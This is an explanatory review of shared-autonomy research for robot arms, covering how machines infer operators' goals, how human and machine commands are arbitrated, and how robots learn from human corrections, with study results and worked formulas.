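An experimenter can list every object on a laboratory table, but a list of the objects in a home soon goes out of date. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, in *Learning to Share Autonomy from Repeated Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that methods requiring the goals beforehand will inevitably break down over long-term use. They want the robot to learn goals from how the user steers it. After someone has steered the arm to open the fridge door several times, the robot should recognise the start of the movement and take over. The user still has to do all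 the work of teleoperating the arm for the first few attempts, and gets no help with a task they do only once.

Another problem is that the machine responds slowly when the operator changes their mind. After three nudges towards A in the earlier example, the odds are 27 to 1. If the operator then switches to B, it takes three nudges towards B just to bring the belief back to 0.5. With the costs in the table, the machine would still push left after the first nudge towards B and would not turn right until the fifth. A real arm would also have moved closer to A by then, making B harder to reach. The model can include a small chance that the goal changes at each step. The machine then responds sooner to a change of mind but takes longer to become confident in any goal.

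Most studies assign participants a single goal, so they don't test what happens when an operator hesitates or switches goals. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes a scenario in which people hesitate and switch repeatedly between pieces of stationery on a desk. The robot's confidence in its predictions then rises and falls, and its help becomes hard to follow unless operators can tell what the robot has inferred.

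Showing operators the machine's estimate should make this easier. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, the study in which feedback improved the robot's guesses, 25 people tried visual and audio displays with more or less detail. They trusted the robot more when the information suited the task than when the display showed all of the robot's estimates. Operators also have to notice the information. Liang and colleagues put pop-up messages on the screen when assistance began, but participants who were concentrating on the camera view overlooked them and sometimes worked against the robot.

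Operators also adapt to the machine. The method of Javdani and colleagues assumes that people steer as if they were getting no help, but a person who feels the arm drifting will push against the drift. If the machine wrongly infers that the goal is A and moves the arm left while the operator wants something straight ahead, the operator will push right to compensate, and the machine will count that push as evidence for B. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, found that people could still reach their goal despite unhelpful assistance by correcting for the way it changed the robot's movement. They argue that designers should treat users as acting intentionally. A push on the joystick is then partly a response to the machine, and a model of the operator has to account for this to interpret the push correctly.

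*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis et al., 2017) describes a robot that makes use of people's willingness to adapt. The robot estimates how readily a person changes strategy in response to its actions. It guides an adaptable person towards a strategy it calculates to be better, sometimes against their preference, and gives way to a stubborn person to keep their trust. Teams performed better as a result, and people continued to trust the robot.

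This works when there is a known measure of success, such as getting past an obstacle by the shorter route. If people can recognise what they want but can't specify it, the machine has no such measure. Someone who insists on an odd route may be stubborn or may care about something the machine has no information about, and the joystick movements look the same in both cases.

### Gaze, language and open lists of goals

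People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so an eye tracker can supply evidence earlier than a joystick can. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), 20 people used a game controller and a camera view to pick items out of a container. The software initially gave each of six possible goals a probability of one sixth. It used gaze data only when the eyes stayed nearly still for at least a tenth of a second, because people take in little during rapid eye movements. To update each item's probability, it multiplied the old probability by the likelihood of the joystick movement and the likelihood of the gaze. It also carried over a fifth of the old probability at each step, so that one stray glance would not change the estimate too much.

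On average, the software reached 90% confidence in an item after 2.60 seconds, and people picked up each item in 4.40 seconds. A predict-then-act system with a 90% threshold would therefore have given no help for more than half of a typical pick. The system tested here began helping earlier and did more as its uncertainty fell. Like hindsight optimisation, it considers all the goals, but it penalises squared distance, so the arm heads for an average of the items' positions, weighted by its belief in each. If its belief is 0.75 for one item and 0.25 for another, it aims three quarters of the way from the second to the first, where there may be nothing to pick up. It gives this aim little weight while it is very uncertain, so the operator can still steer away.

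Genua and colleagues compared their system with two others. One used distances to decide which items to help with, but the items lay so close together that it often pulled towards the wrong one, so it took 24.70 seconds per item. The other had the right item specified from the start but left the operator to steer alone until the arm was close, and it still took 11.22 seconds. In this task at least, helping early was more useful than having the goal specified in advance.

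The extra speed didn't make people feel noticeably less in control. They rated their control at 5.65 out of 7 with the new system and 5.80 with the one that helped only near the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a better result than in the 2015 grasping study. The experiment can't show how much of the result is due to gaze, because Genua and colleagues have not yet tested their system without the eye tracker. The task was also short and the operators were young, with an average age of 22. Someone who looks around the container while thinking about what to pick up next would give the system less reliable evidence.

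A spoken instruction can set the prior in the same calculation. If a person asks for melon and two of the three bites are melon, the machine can start by giving each of those two a probability of one half, then use the joystick input to decide between them. An instruction can thus rule out many goals at once, and the machine can use the joystick input to work out details the person didn't put into words. But if the person misspoke or the machine misheard, a prior of zero on the third bite is a problem because no amount of steering can raise it. A small positive prior is safer.

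Large pretrained models reduce the need to list goals by hand. *Casper* (2025) uses vision-language models, which interpret images together with text, to infer a wide range of intentions during assistive teleoperation. Such a model can use general knowledge of what people do with the objects in view, such as that someone who moves a full kettle towards a cup probably wants to pour. *GUIDER* describes a system by Belsare and colleagues that recognises what people want on a tabletop from camera images alone, without a fixed set of targets.

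*GUIDER* assigns probabilities to the grasps that are feasible in the scene instead of to a list of named objects. It can therefore handle the salt shaker, as long as the camera can see it and the gripper can hold it. It doesn't cover an operator who wants to push the shaker aside, or to hold the arm still above the table while they think. Earlier systems mostly built the inference into the software that controls the arm. *GUIDER* produces only the probabilities, so designers can use them with different rules for sharing control.

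## What happens when human and machine commands are mixed?

Even when the software has estimated the operator's goal, its command may differ from the joystick's, and the arm can make only one movement at a time. An arbitration rule combines the two commands many times a second. A poor rule can cancel the benefit of a good estimate, or combine two safe commands into a movement that causes a collision.

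### The blending formula

The most common rule is blending, a weighted average of the two commands:

executed command = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × operator's command

Here α is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the operator teleoperates the robot directly, and at α = 1 the robot acts autonomously. If α is 0.3 and the operator steers right at 10 centimetres a second while the machine steers forward at the same speed, the arm moves right at 7 centimetres a second and forward at 3.

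*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that many older forms of assistance are special cases of this formula. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) gives examples. In one scheme, the operator pushes a cylinder into a socket while the robot controls the cylinder's tilt, so α is 1 for the tilt and 0 for everything else. In another, the robot takes over once the gripper is close to an object, so α jumps from 0 to 1. In other schemes, α never reaches 1. Predict-then-act also fits the formula, with α jumping at the confidence threshold.

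Putting different schemes into one formula makes it possible to vary α and hold the rest constant. Dragan and colleagues had eight students move their own arms to make a robot reach for one of two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, give the measure of confidence that set α:

confidence = max(0, 1 − distance to the predicted object / D)

where D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. A timid version raised α with confidence but stopped short of full control. An aggressive version took over as soon as confidence passed a minimum. In half of the tasks the robot began by predicting the wrong object.

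When the robot's prediction was correct and the reach was hard, every participant finished sooner with aggressive help. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, participants were split between aggressive and timid help. When the prediction was wrong, timid help was faster, because people could still pull the arm away. Dragan and colleagues estimated from the completion times that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure comes from eight people and one kind of reach, so it won't carry over to other robots, but the trade-off between aggressive and timid help should.

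### Two safe commands, one collision

Suppose an obstacle one metre wide stands straight ahead. The operator steers to pass one metre to the right of its centre, and the machine steers to pass one metre to the left. Both paths are safe. Counting right as positive, the blended path passes the obstacle at

sideways position = α × (−1) + (1 − α) × (+1) = 1 − 2α

The robot runs into the middle of the obstacle at α = 0.5. Even if the robot had no width, it would hit the obstacle at any α between 0.25 and 0.75.

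Trautman (2015) raised this objection in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, when blending was already the standard method for assistive wheelchairs. A designer can prevent the collision by setting α either high or low, but with a high α the machine overrides an operator whose choice was safe, and with a low α the operator gets hardly any help.

Averaging is sometimes the right thing to do, and Trautman worked out when. Suppose the machine has a single best path and rates other paths along a bell curve, lower the further they are from it. Suppose it also treats the operator's command as the centre of a bell curve. The best compromise is then exactly a blend, with

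α = operator's variance / (operator's variance + machine's variance)

where the variance is the width of each curve, or how far the best path may be from the command. If the operator's variance is three times the machine's, α is 0.75. But an obstacle with a way round on each side gives two peaks with a valley between them, and the average can fall in the valley. Trautman proved that blending is in general not the best choice when either side has several good options, however one measures agreement between them.

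His alternative keeps all the machine's good paths under consideration and scores each one:

score of a path = machine's rating of the path × closeness to the operator's command

Suppose the machine rates the path to the left of an obstacle 0.6 and the path to the right 0.4. The operator is steering along the right path, so its closeness to the command is 1, while the left path's is 0.02. Multiplying rating by closeness gives the left path 0.012 and the right path 0.4, so the robot goes right. If the operator steers straight at the obstacle, the two safe paths are about equally close to the command, and the robot takes one of them without needing a separate rule for dangerous commands.

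Trautman also found a statistical mistake in some systems that infer a goal before they blend. These systems use the joystick input to infer the goal, plan a path to it, and then average that path with the joystick command, so they count the same evidence twice. His paper contains no experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), other researchers have since applied the approach to wheelchair navigation.

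### Fixed blend, takeover and agreement

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three arbitration rules on a robot arm driven by π0.5, a pretrained VLA. Under each rule the VLA has full control while the operator leaves the joystick alone. When the operator pushes, a fixed blend sets α to 0.5 and a takeover rule sets it to 0. The remaining rule depends on how well the two commands agree:

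α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the commands, taking movement and rotation together.

| Angle between the commands | α, fixed blend | α, takeover | α, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 180° (opposite directions) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.002 |

The takeover rule is a corrective intervention rather than shared autonomy, because the machine contributes nothing to the arm's movement while the operator is pushing. Averaging the human and machine commands makes little sense for opening and closing the gripper, so Zhou and colleagues treated the gripper separately. The operator's choice held for five seconds on the real robot and, in simulation, until the policy had changed its own gripper command twice.

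The agreement rule doesn't prevent the averaging failure. If the operator steers 45° to the right of an obstacle and the machine 45° to the left, their commands are at right angles, α is 0.5 and the robot goes straight at the obstacle. If each steers only 30° away, the angle between them is 60° and the machine gets 95% of the control. Their shared forward motion counts as agreement, so the robot passes on the left although the operator is steering right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that objects may hit obstacles under both the fixed blend and the agreement rule. Under the agreement rule, the operator can back the robot out by pushing directly against its movement.

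Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also controlled a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. Participants didn't know which rule was active. The workload scores are raw NASA-TLX averages out of 100.

| | VLA alone | Teleoperation | Fixed blend | Agreement | Takeover |
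|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Time under human control, simulation | 0% | 100% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 32.2% |
| Time under human control, real arm | 0% | 100% | 45.4% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| Workload, simulation | – | 49.0 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Workload, real arm | – | 53.8 | 38.5 | 41.2 | 36.2 |

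On the real arm, each of the three rules roughly doubled the success rate of teleoperation, while people steered for less than half the time. Takeover had the highest success rate, and six of the 13 participants ranked it first. Four chose the fixed blend, three chose agreement and nobody chose teleoperation. But Zhou and colleagues tested each rule only against teleoperation, so takeover's lead over agreement may be due to chance.

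In simulation, the fixed blend did no better than teleoperation and was slightly more work. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because one task required people to push against the VLA's movement for a long time. If the operator and the VLA push equally hard in opposite directions, the fixed blend gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, and the arm stays still until the 30-second limit runs out. If the VLA pushes half as hard, the arm moves at a quarter of the speed the operator asked for. Under the other two rules, it moves at almost full speed. The fixed blend did much better on the real arm, perhaps because neither task there required such a long push against the VLA.

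### How far the SAPS results reach

The study used only four tasks, and the VLA by itself succeeded at them 8.3% of the time. Nearly any sensible human input should help a policy that weak, so the study provides little evidence about how much weight a competent machine should get. The conditions also made teleoperation difficult, since people had a flat webcam picture and 50 seconds for each attempt on the real arm. When an expert stood in the same room and did three other tasks, teleoperation succeeded 100% of the time, the agreement rule 98.3%, and the fixed blend 93.3%.

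Zhou and colleagues also tested a stronger VLA policy on CALVIN, a simulated kitchen benchmark. It completed 91.3% of subtasks alone. When an expert steered on 13.7% of steps under the agreement rule, the rate rose to 94.9%, and the robot finished 23 of 30 chains of five subtasks instead of 19. Teleoperation alone completed 47.4% of subtasks within the time limit and 86.8% with three times as long. So the operator was slower and somewhat less successful than the machine but still improved its results by stepping in. However, the gain is much smaller than with the weak policy, and a difference of four chains could be luck.

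Another participant, a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, used large joysticks and buttons that he worked with his shoulders. On the real arm, assistance cut his task times by 15.5% with no change in success. But he rated the workload lower for teleoperation (27.5) than for the three rules (36.7 to 44.2), and he ranked teleoperation first. He had years of experience with robot arms but no training with the new rules. His ratings fit the preference for control that other users of assistive arms have shown.

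### Letting uncertainty set the weight

A rule that looks only at the two commands can't tell whether the machine has a good idea of the goal. Genua and colleagues, who used gaze and joystick movements to infer which item people wanted from a container, base α on how uncertain that inference is. Their measure is entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain:

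uncertainty = −(sum over goals of belief × log belief) / log(number of goals)

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of goals keeps the result between 0 and 1. The software then looks for the arm position with the lowest cost:

cost = uncertainty × (distance to the operator's commanded position)² + (1 − uncertainty) × sum over goals of belief × (distance to the goal)²

This looks quite different from blending. But leaving aside limits on speed and obstacles, the cost is lowest at

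uncertainty × operator's position + (1 − uncertainty) × average of the goals, weighted by belief

which is the blending formula with α = 1 − uncertainty. With six equally likely items α is 0, so the operator is teleoperating. If the belief in one item is 0.9 and the other five share the rest equally, α is 0.73.

In the comparison with two distance-based systems, people moved the joystick 60% less than with the better of the two, and the arm's path shrank from 0.84 to 0.47 metres. However, none of the NASA-TLX workload scales differed significantly from those for the better distance-based system. The tasks took only seconds, and people already rated that system as easy to use.

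The rule can leave the machine with most of the control while it heads for an empty spot between two items. For example, if two of the six items each have a belief of 0.5 and the other four have none, α is 0.61. The software forbids positions too close to known obstacles, so a bad average can take the arm somewhere useless but shouldn't make it hit a known obstacle. The machine can also be certain but wrong, because low entropy shows only certainty. If the operator's goal isn't on the list, the machine could still have nearly all the control.

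### Assistants that correct a rough command

Software can treat the operator's command as a rough version of a good one and look for the good one nearby, instead of averaging two commands. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an assistant that chose, among the actions with a high enough expected score, the one most similar to the operator's. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues point out two drawbacks of such training in *To the Noise and Back* (2023). It needs a reward function for the task, and it takes so many attempts that researchers have to replace the person with a simulated operator. If real people steer differently, the assistant may not suit them.

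Yoneda and colleagues need only recordings of good behaviour. They train a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise step by step into actions like those in the recordings. To assist someone, the software first adds noise to that person's command:

noisy command = √a × operator's command + √(1 − a) × random noise

where a starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the software adds more steps of noise. The model then removes the noise, which moves the command towards actions that are common in the recordings. The designer chooses the share of the full noising process to run. At a share of 0 the command comes out unchanged. At 1 nothing of it survives, and the model produces a good action that has nothing to do with what the operator asked for.

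In the earlier obstacle example, the good actions are at −1 (left) and +1 (right). If the operator pushes weakly right, at 0.3, and a little noise is added, the model will usually move the command to the nearer good action, +1. With a lot of noise, the result may just as well be −1. Blending the operator's command with that of a machine that prefers the left would instead pull it towards the obstacle.

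More recent work has adapted this idea to large pretrained policies. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, found that the 2023 method works badly with π0.5, because the model generates 32 numbers for each step of a movement and the robot uses only eight of them. A joystick command says nothing about the other 24, and filling them with noise produced erratic movements. Song and colleagues instead let the VLA generate its action as usual and steer the process along the way, using Bayes' rule:

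P(action | joystick command) ∝ P(joystick command | action) × P(action)

P(action) comes from the VLA, and the other factor is higher for actions that resemble the joystick command. Like Trautman's score, the product favours good actions close to what the operator asked for. In practice the software repeatedly pulls the unfinished action towards the command:

pull ∝ (joystick command − predicted action) / (remaining noise + operator's variance)

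Setting the operator's variance low keeps the arm close to the joystick command, and setting it high gives the VLA more influence. Song and colleagues' method moved the arm much more smoothly than the 2023 method did, with jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) lower by a factor of 6.7. It also produced significantly shorter paths than ordinary blending when the task was to put a grape in a drawer. The researchers report that blending becomes ineffective when the VLA has several possible actions that conflict with the operator's command. Trautman had described this failure but had not tested it.

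Assistron also prompts the person for help. The VLA carries out spoken instructions alone until it is about to open or close the gripper and a wrist camera shows that an object is close. The joystick then vibrates, and the person guides the grasp or release. They can also step in at any other time. Seventeen novices used the system to tidy a table in five subtasks, such as opening a drawer and standing a pen in a cup.

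The VLA alone completed 13.7% of the subtasks, people with Assistron 91.3%, and people with only a joystick 96.3%. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (324.5 seconds against 305.9), but people were steering or speaking for just 56.5% of that time and reported less mental and physical effort. They also trusted Assistron less. Its success rate was lower because the VLA sometimes misinterpreted the task and people had to override it by hand. For example, after opening the drawer, the VLA kept the arm there instead of moving it to fetch the grape, until the user pulled the arm back.

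Assistron and SAPS both used π0.5, but SAPS had a much higher success rate than teleoperation, while Assistron did not. The time limits probably explain much of the difference. Assistron's users had seven minutes for the whole task, and nearly all of them could complete it with a joystick alone. When people can already do a task without assistance, assistance mainly saves effort.

### When the operator's signal is too weak

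Some people can't give a clear command at all. A brain–computer interface estimates a person's intended movement from their brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp don't require surgery, but they pick up a very noisy signal. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues added AI assistants to such an interface. With their help, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a computer cursor at 3.9 times the unaided rate. The same participant also used a robot arm to move blocks to specified places, which they couldn't do without the assistant.

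This is a bigger benefit than any joystick user got from Assistron, although the evidence comes from one person with paralysis and two laboratory tasks. Assistance is most justified when direct control fails, but that is also when the operator's signal has the least power to correct the machine. In Trautman's formula, a decoded command with nine times the machine's variance gives α = 0.9, so the machine's predictions largely determine the movement. A hit rate measures how often the cursor reaches the assigned targets, not whether someone could use the same system to do something its designers hadn't expected.

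### When help overrides the operator

Even a clear command can be overridden if the machine rates the intended movement as unlikely enough. In the obstacle example, the robot took the right-hand path because the machine rated it 0.4. If it had rated that path 0.001 and the left one 0.999, the scores would be 0.001 and 0.02, and the robot would go left even though the operator steered right. Assistron has the same problem. Song and colleagues assume that people's corrections resemble something the VLA might do, and suggest that future versions should detect when they don't and switch to teleoperation.

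Letting go of the joystick doesn't necessarily stop the machine. Under all three SAPS rules, the VLA has full control when there is no input, so an operator who wants the arm to wait must keep steering. In the experiment with timid and aggressive help, some people didn't realise that the robot had taken over. They were following its movements with their own arms, but thought it was matching theirs very well. This did no harm while the robot was heading for the right object, but people who don't know they have lost control may not notice when it makes a mistake.

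Operators can feel the conflict if the controller pushes back on their hand. *SoftNash* (2025) studied guidance from a motorised handle that steers the user along a path, and measured how much the user and the handle pushed against each other relative to the help delivered. Twelve people tried eight forms of assistance. With moderately soft guidance, they were about as accurate as with conventional guidance, had considerably less conflict and workload, and felt more in control. The task was to follow a three-dimensional path, so the designers knew the right movement in advance.

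Takeover has an advantage when nobody can specify the right movement, because any deliberate push moves the arm the way the operator wants, even if the machine assigned that movement a low probability. But the operator gets no help with the movement during the push, which is hardest on people with weak or noisy signals.

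## What can a machine learn from being corrected?

A person who takes over can train the machine as well as fix its current movement. But steering for a few seconds doesn't reveal the person's reasons, and researchers have found several ways to interpret the correction.

### Compounding error

Even if the operator demonstrates perfectly, a policy trained on demonstrations alone learns what to do only in situations the operator reached. When it makes a small mistake, it ends up somewhere slightly different from anything in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move further away. Researchers call this compounding error. For example, if the operator always brought the fork straight to the plate, no recording shows how to recover when the fork is ten centimetres to the left.

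Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, an attempt lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1. Then

policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 100, which would mean that every step went wrong. In a milder case, a policy that has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

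The bound is much lower if the policy learns from corrections in the situations that it reaches itself. If ε is its error rate in those situations, then

policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uεT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything from then on. With u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 100.

u is low only if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, as when a fork has drifted to the left. If a plate has been dropped, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100. The comparison between 1 and 100 also assumes the same ε in both cases. A policy that has to handle its own mistakes encounters a wider range of situations, so it may need more data to keep its error rate at 1%.

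### DAgger and HG-DAgger

Ross and colleagues called their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert demonstrates the task, and the machine trains a first policy on the recordings. The machine then attempts the task with this policy, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The machine adds these answers to the recordings, trains a new policy on all the data and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, because a poor policy leads to situations that would never arise under a better one.

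This is awkward for a human expert, who has to work the joystick while the robot does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people are likely to give worse answers this way, because the robot's failure to respond feels like a delay in the controls. This setup can also be unsafe. In HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), the person watches and takes full control when the policy is doing badly, and the robot learns to imitate what the person did. In simulated and real driving tests, this worked better than DAgger and plain imitation.

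The drawback is that the machine gets no answers in situations where the person does nothing. Ross and colleagues' bound assumes an answer for every situation the policy reaches, so it doesn't automatically apply to HG-DAgger.

### Four readings of one intervention

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a bowl of soup to someone at a table. The person watches for five seconds without doing anything. The bowl is about to pass over a laptop, so they take over, spend two seconds steering it around the laptop, and then give back control.

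HG-DAgger treats the two seconds of steering as actions to copy. At 20 commands a second, the machine gets 40 examples of what to do near the laptop, but it learns nothing from the five seconds before the steering.

RLIF, a method from 2023, instead treats a takeover as a sign that the machine had been doing something wrong. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes RLIF as giving a negative reward to the situations just before a takeover and using reinforcement learning to find behaviour that people don't interrupt. This can work even if the person steers badly, as long as they had a good reason to take over. However, the designer has to decide how far back the penalty should go. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the estimated value of up to ten of the robot's actions, or one second of movement, before each takeover.

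A correction also implies a comparison. The robot had planned a path over the laptop and the person replaced it with a path around, so they presumably consider the second path better. Bajcsy and colleagues used physical corrections in this way in 2017 to update the robot's estimate of what the person wants. The corrected path doesn't have to be good, only better than the plan. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the bowl, the noisy choice model leads to a simple rule:

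change in a feature's weight ∝ feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path

Spencer and colleagues also use the five seconds in which the person did nothing. They treat silence as weak approval, because the person saw the machine's actions and let them pass. Silence takes no effort, and a machine that works reasonably well gets a lot of it.

| Reading | Part of the recording | Lesson for the machine | What makes it unreliable |
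|---|---|---|---|
| Actions to copy | The two seconds of steering | Steer like this near the laptop | Clumsy steering |
| Blame | The moments before the takeover | Avoid getting into this position | A late or needless takeover |
| Comparison | The steering and the plan it replaced | The path around is better than the path over | A reason the machine can't represent |
| Weak approval | The five seconds of silence | This part was acceptable | A person who missed a mistake |

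People miss some mistakes and correct some actions that didn't need it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes and corrected it by hand when they saw fit. Half of them worked with a good robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials without help, and half with a poor one, which would have succeeded in 25%. People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the good robot's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's successes and 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

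On those averages, about a quarter of the poor robot's uncorrected trials would be failures, compared with 1% of the good robot's. The paper instead reports 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, which reverses the order and is hard to reconcile with the other rates. A missed failure harms learning more than a needless correction does, because the needless correction still shows the machine the right goal, while silence after a failure suggests that the failure was acceptable.

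A machine can combine several interpretations of a correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) turned 876 corrections from 120 people into implied comparisons. One set compares 30 points on the corrected path with the matching points on the plan it replaced. Another compares neighbouring moments before the takeover, on the assumption that the person liked each moment less than the one before. Each set trains a separate value function, which estimates how good the person would consider the robot's situation.

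The comparisons with the replaced plan worked best for inferring where the person wanted the robot to put an object. The comparisons from before the takeover worked best for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the other set. So the timing and direction of a correction carry different information. Using both value functions gave results close to the best on each test, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang has not yet used these value functions to train a robot, so it is unclear how much they would reduce the need for further corrections.

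### When the robot lacks the right concept

The comparison reading depends on which features the robot can represent. Suppose its reward function includes the bowl's height above the table and its distance from the person, but nothing about laptops. The planned path passes 30 centimetres from the person, and the corrected path passes 60 centimetres away at the same height. The rule leaves the weight on height unchanged and raises the weight on distance from the person. The robot will carry soup further from people even when there is no laptop. If the laptop is on the far side of the table, the robot is more likely than before to carry soup over it.

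Bobu and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2020. According to Wang, their method estimates how confident the robot can be that its current model explains a correction. In the noisy choice model, a correction that makes no sense under any reward function the robot can represent suggests a low β, so the robot should learn little from it. If height were the only feature, no preference about height would explain why someone pushed the bowl sideways. The robot would avoid drawing a false conclusion, but it would learn nothing about laptops, and the person would have to correct it again the next day.

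This check wouldn't catch the mistake in the first example, because a wish to keep soup at a distance explains the push well. The robot would need further corrections, with the laptop in other places, before its explanation stopped fitting. A designer could add the missing feature, but only if someone can say what it is. People who can recognise good behaviour but not describe it may be unable to name the feature.

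Policies that map camera images directly to actions don't need a list of features, but they have a similar problem. A policy that copies the detour may associate it with the laptop, the edge of the table or the person's sleeve, and one correction can't show which of these matters.

### How good are people's corrections?

Copying corrections makes sense if people steer well when they take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with eight people experienced in teleoperation. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The sessions produced about 200,000 steps of data, around 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task to estimate how many steps the robot was from success at any moment and how good each action was.

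People tended to take over after the robot had stopped getting closer to the goal or had started to move away from it. Many models of human supervision assume instead that people step in when the robot takes a bad action, but the robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available action, whether or not people stepped in. A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the interventions in data set aside for testing, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. However, fewer than one in five of the progress rule's predictions were right, so it can't reliably predict when a particular person will step in.

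If people take over in response to several seconds of stalled progress, the action just before the takeover may be no worse than those that came before it, so it may be a mistake to treat the takeover as evidence against that action in particular.

People often steered poorly. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Reaching the goal took 3.16 times as many steps on average after an action taken during an intervention as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in people's full demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended further from success than it started.

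People might steer worse in an intervention because they have to start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached, and because they may have a different strategy in mind, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was about to grasp it from the right. The reference policy is also a learned estimate, which may undervalue strategies that it doesn't use itself. Participants steered through two camera views with a device that couldn't rotate the gripper, so people might do better with other equipment. But the results are still a problem for any method that assumes a correction is a good demonstration.

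### Practising with corrections

Reinforcement learning can treat a correction as a suggestion and test whether it works. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, the best-known early system of this kind. An operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, along with examples of success and failure that train a classifier to recognise a finished task. The robot then practises, earning a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo.

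A network called a critic estimates how much future reward each action will lead to, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. Half of the data in each training step comes from a store of demonstrations and corrections, so human input keeps its influence as data from the robot's own attempts accumulates. But the policy can depart from what the human did whenever the critic's estimate is higher for another action.

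HIL-SERL, which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of twelve tasks, including plugging in computer parts and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%. In most cases the imitation method was HG-DAgger, trained with the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of corrections. HIL-SERL also took 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation learning. Imitation can't easily become faster than the operator, while reinforcement learning favours quicker routes because early rewards count for more than late ones.

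Corrections were essential for some of the tasks. Without them, success fell from 100% to 48% for inserting a memory card and to 0% for fitting part of a car dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that leaves little time for correction.

HIL-SERL has performed much worse in later comparisons. The ReF-HIL study gave each method the same 20 demonstrations, then tested the resulting policies without human help in 60 attempts per task.

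| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Pick up a plug and insert it | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route a cable with two branches | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

Here HG-DAgger beats HIL-SERL on every task, the opposite of the 2024 result. Training time is probably part of the reason. ReF-HIL needed only 18 to 63 minutes of practice to reach 90% success, and Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that HIL-SERL failed to learn within a limited number of steps. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, the critic needs many attempts to learn which early actions led to it. With imitation, the policy can learn useful actions straight away. The teams also had to adapt HIL-SERL to their own robots, and researchers usually know their own method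 best.

ReF-HIL speeds up the critic's learning by training a second value function on successful human behaviour, which keeps the main critic from undervaluing the human way of doing the task. It also limits the search to actions that resemble what people did in similar situations. Within that range, the policy can choose whichever action the critic rates highest.

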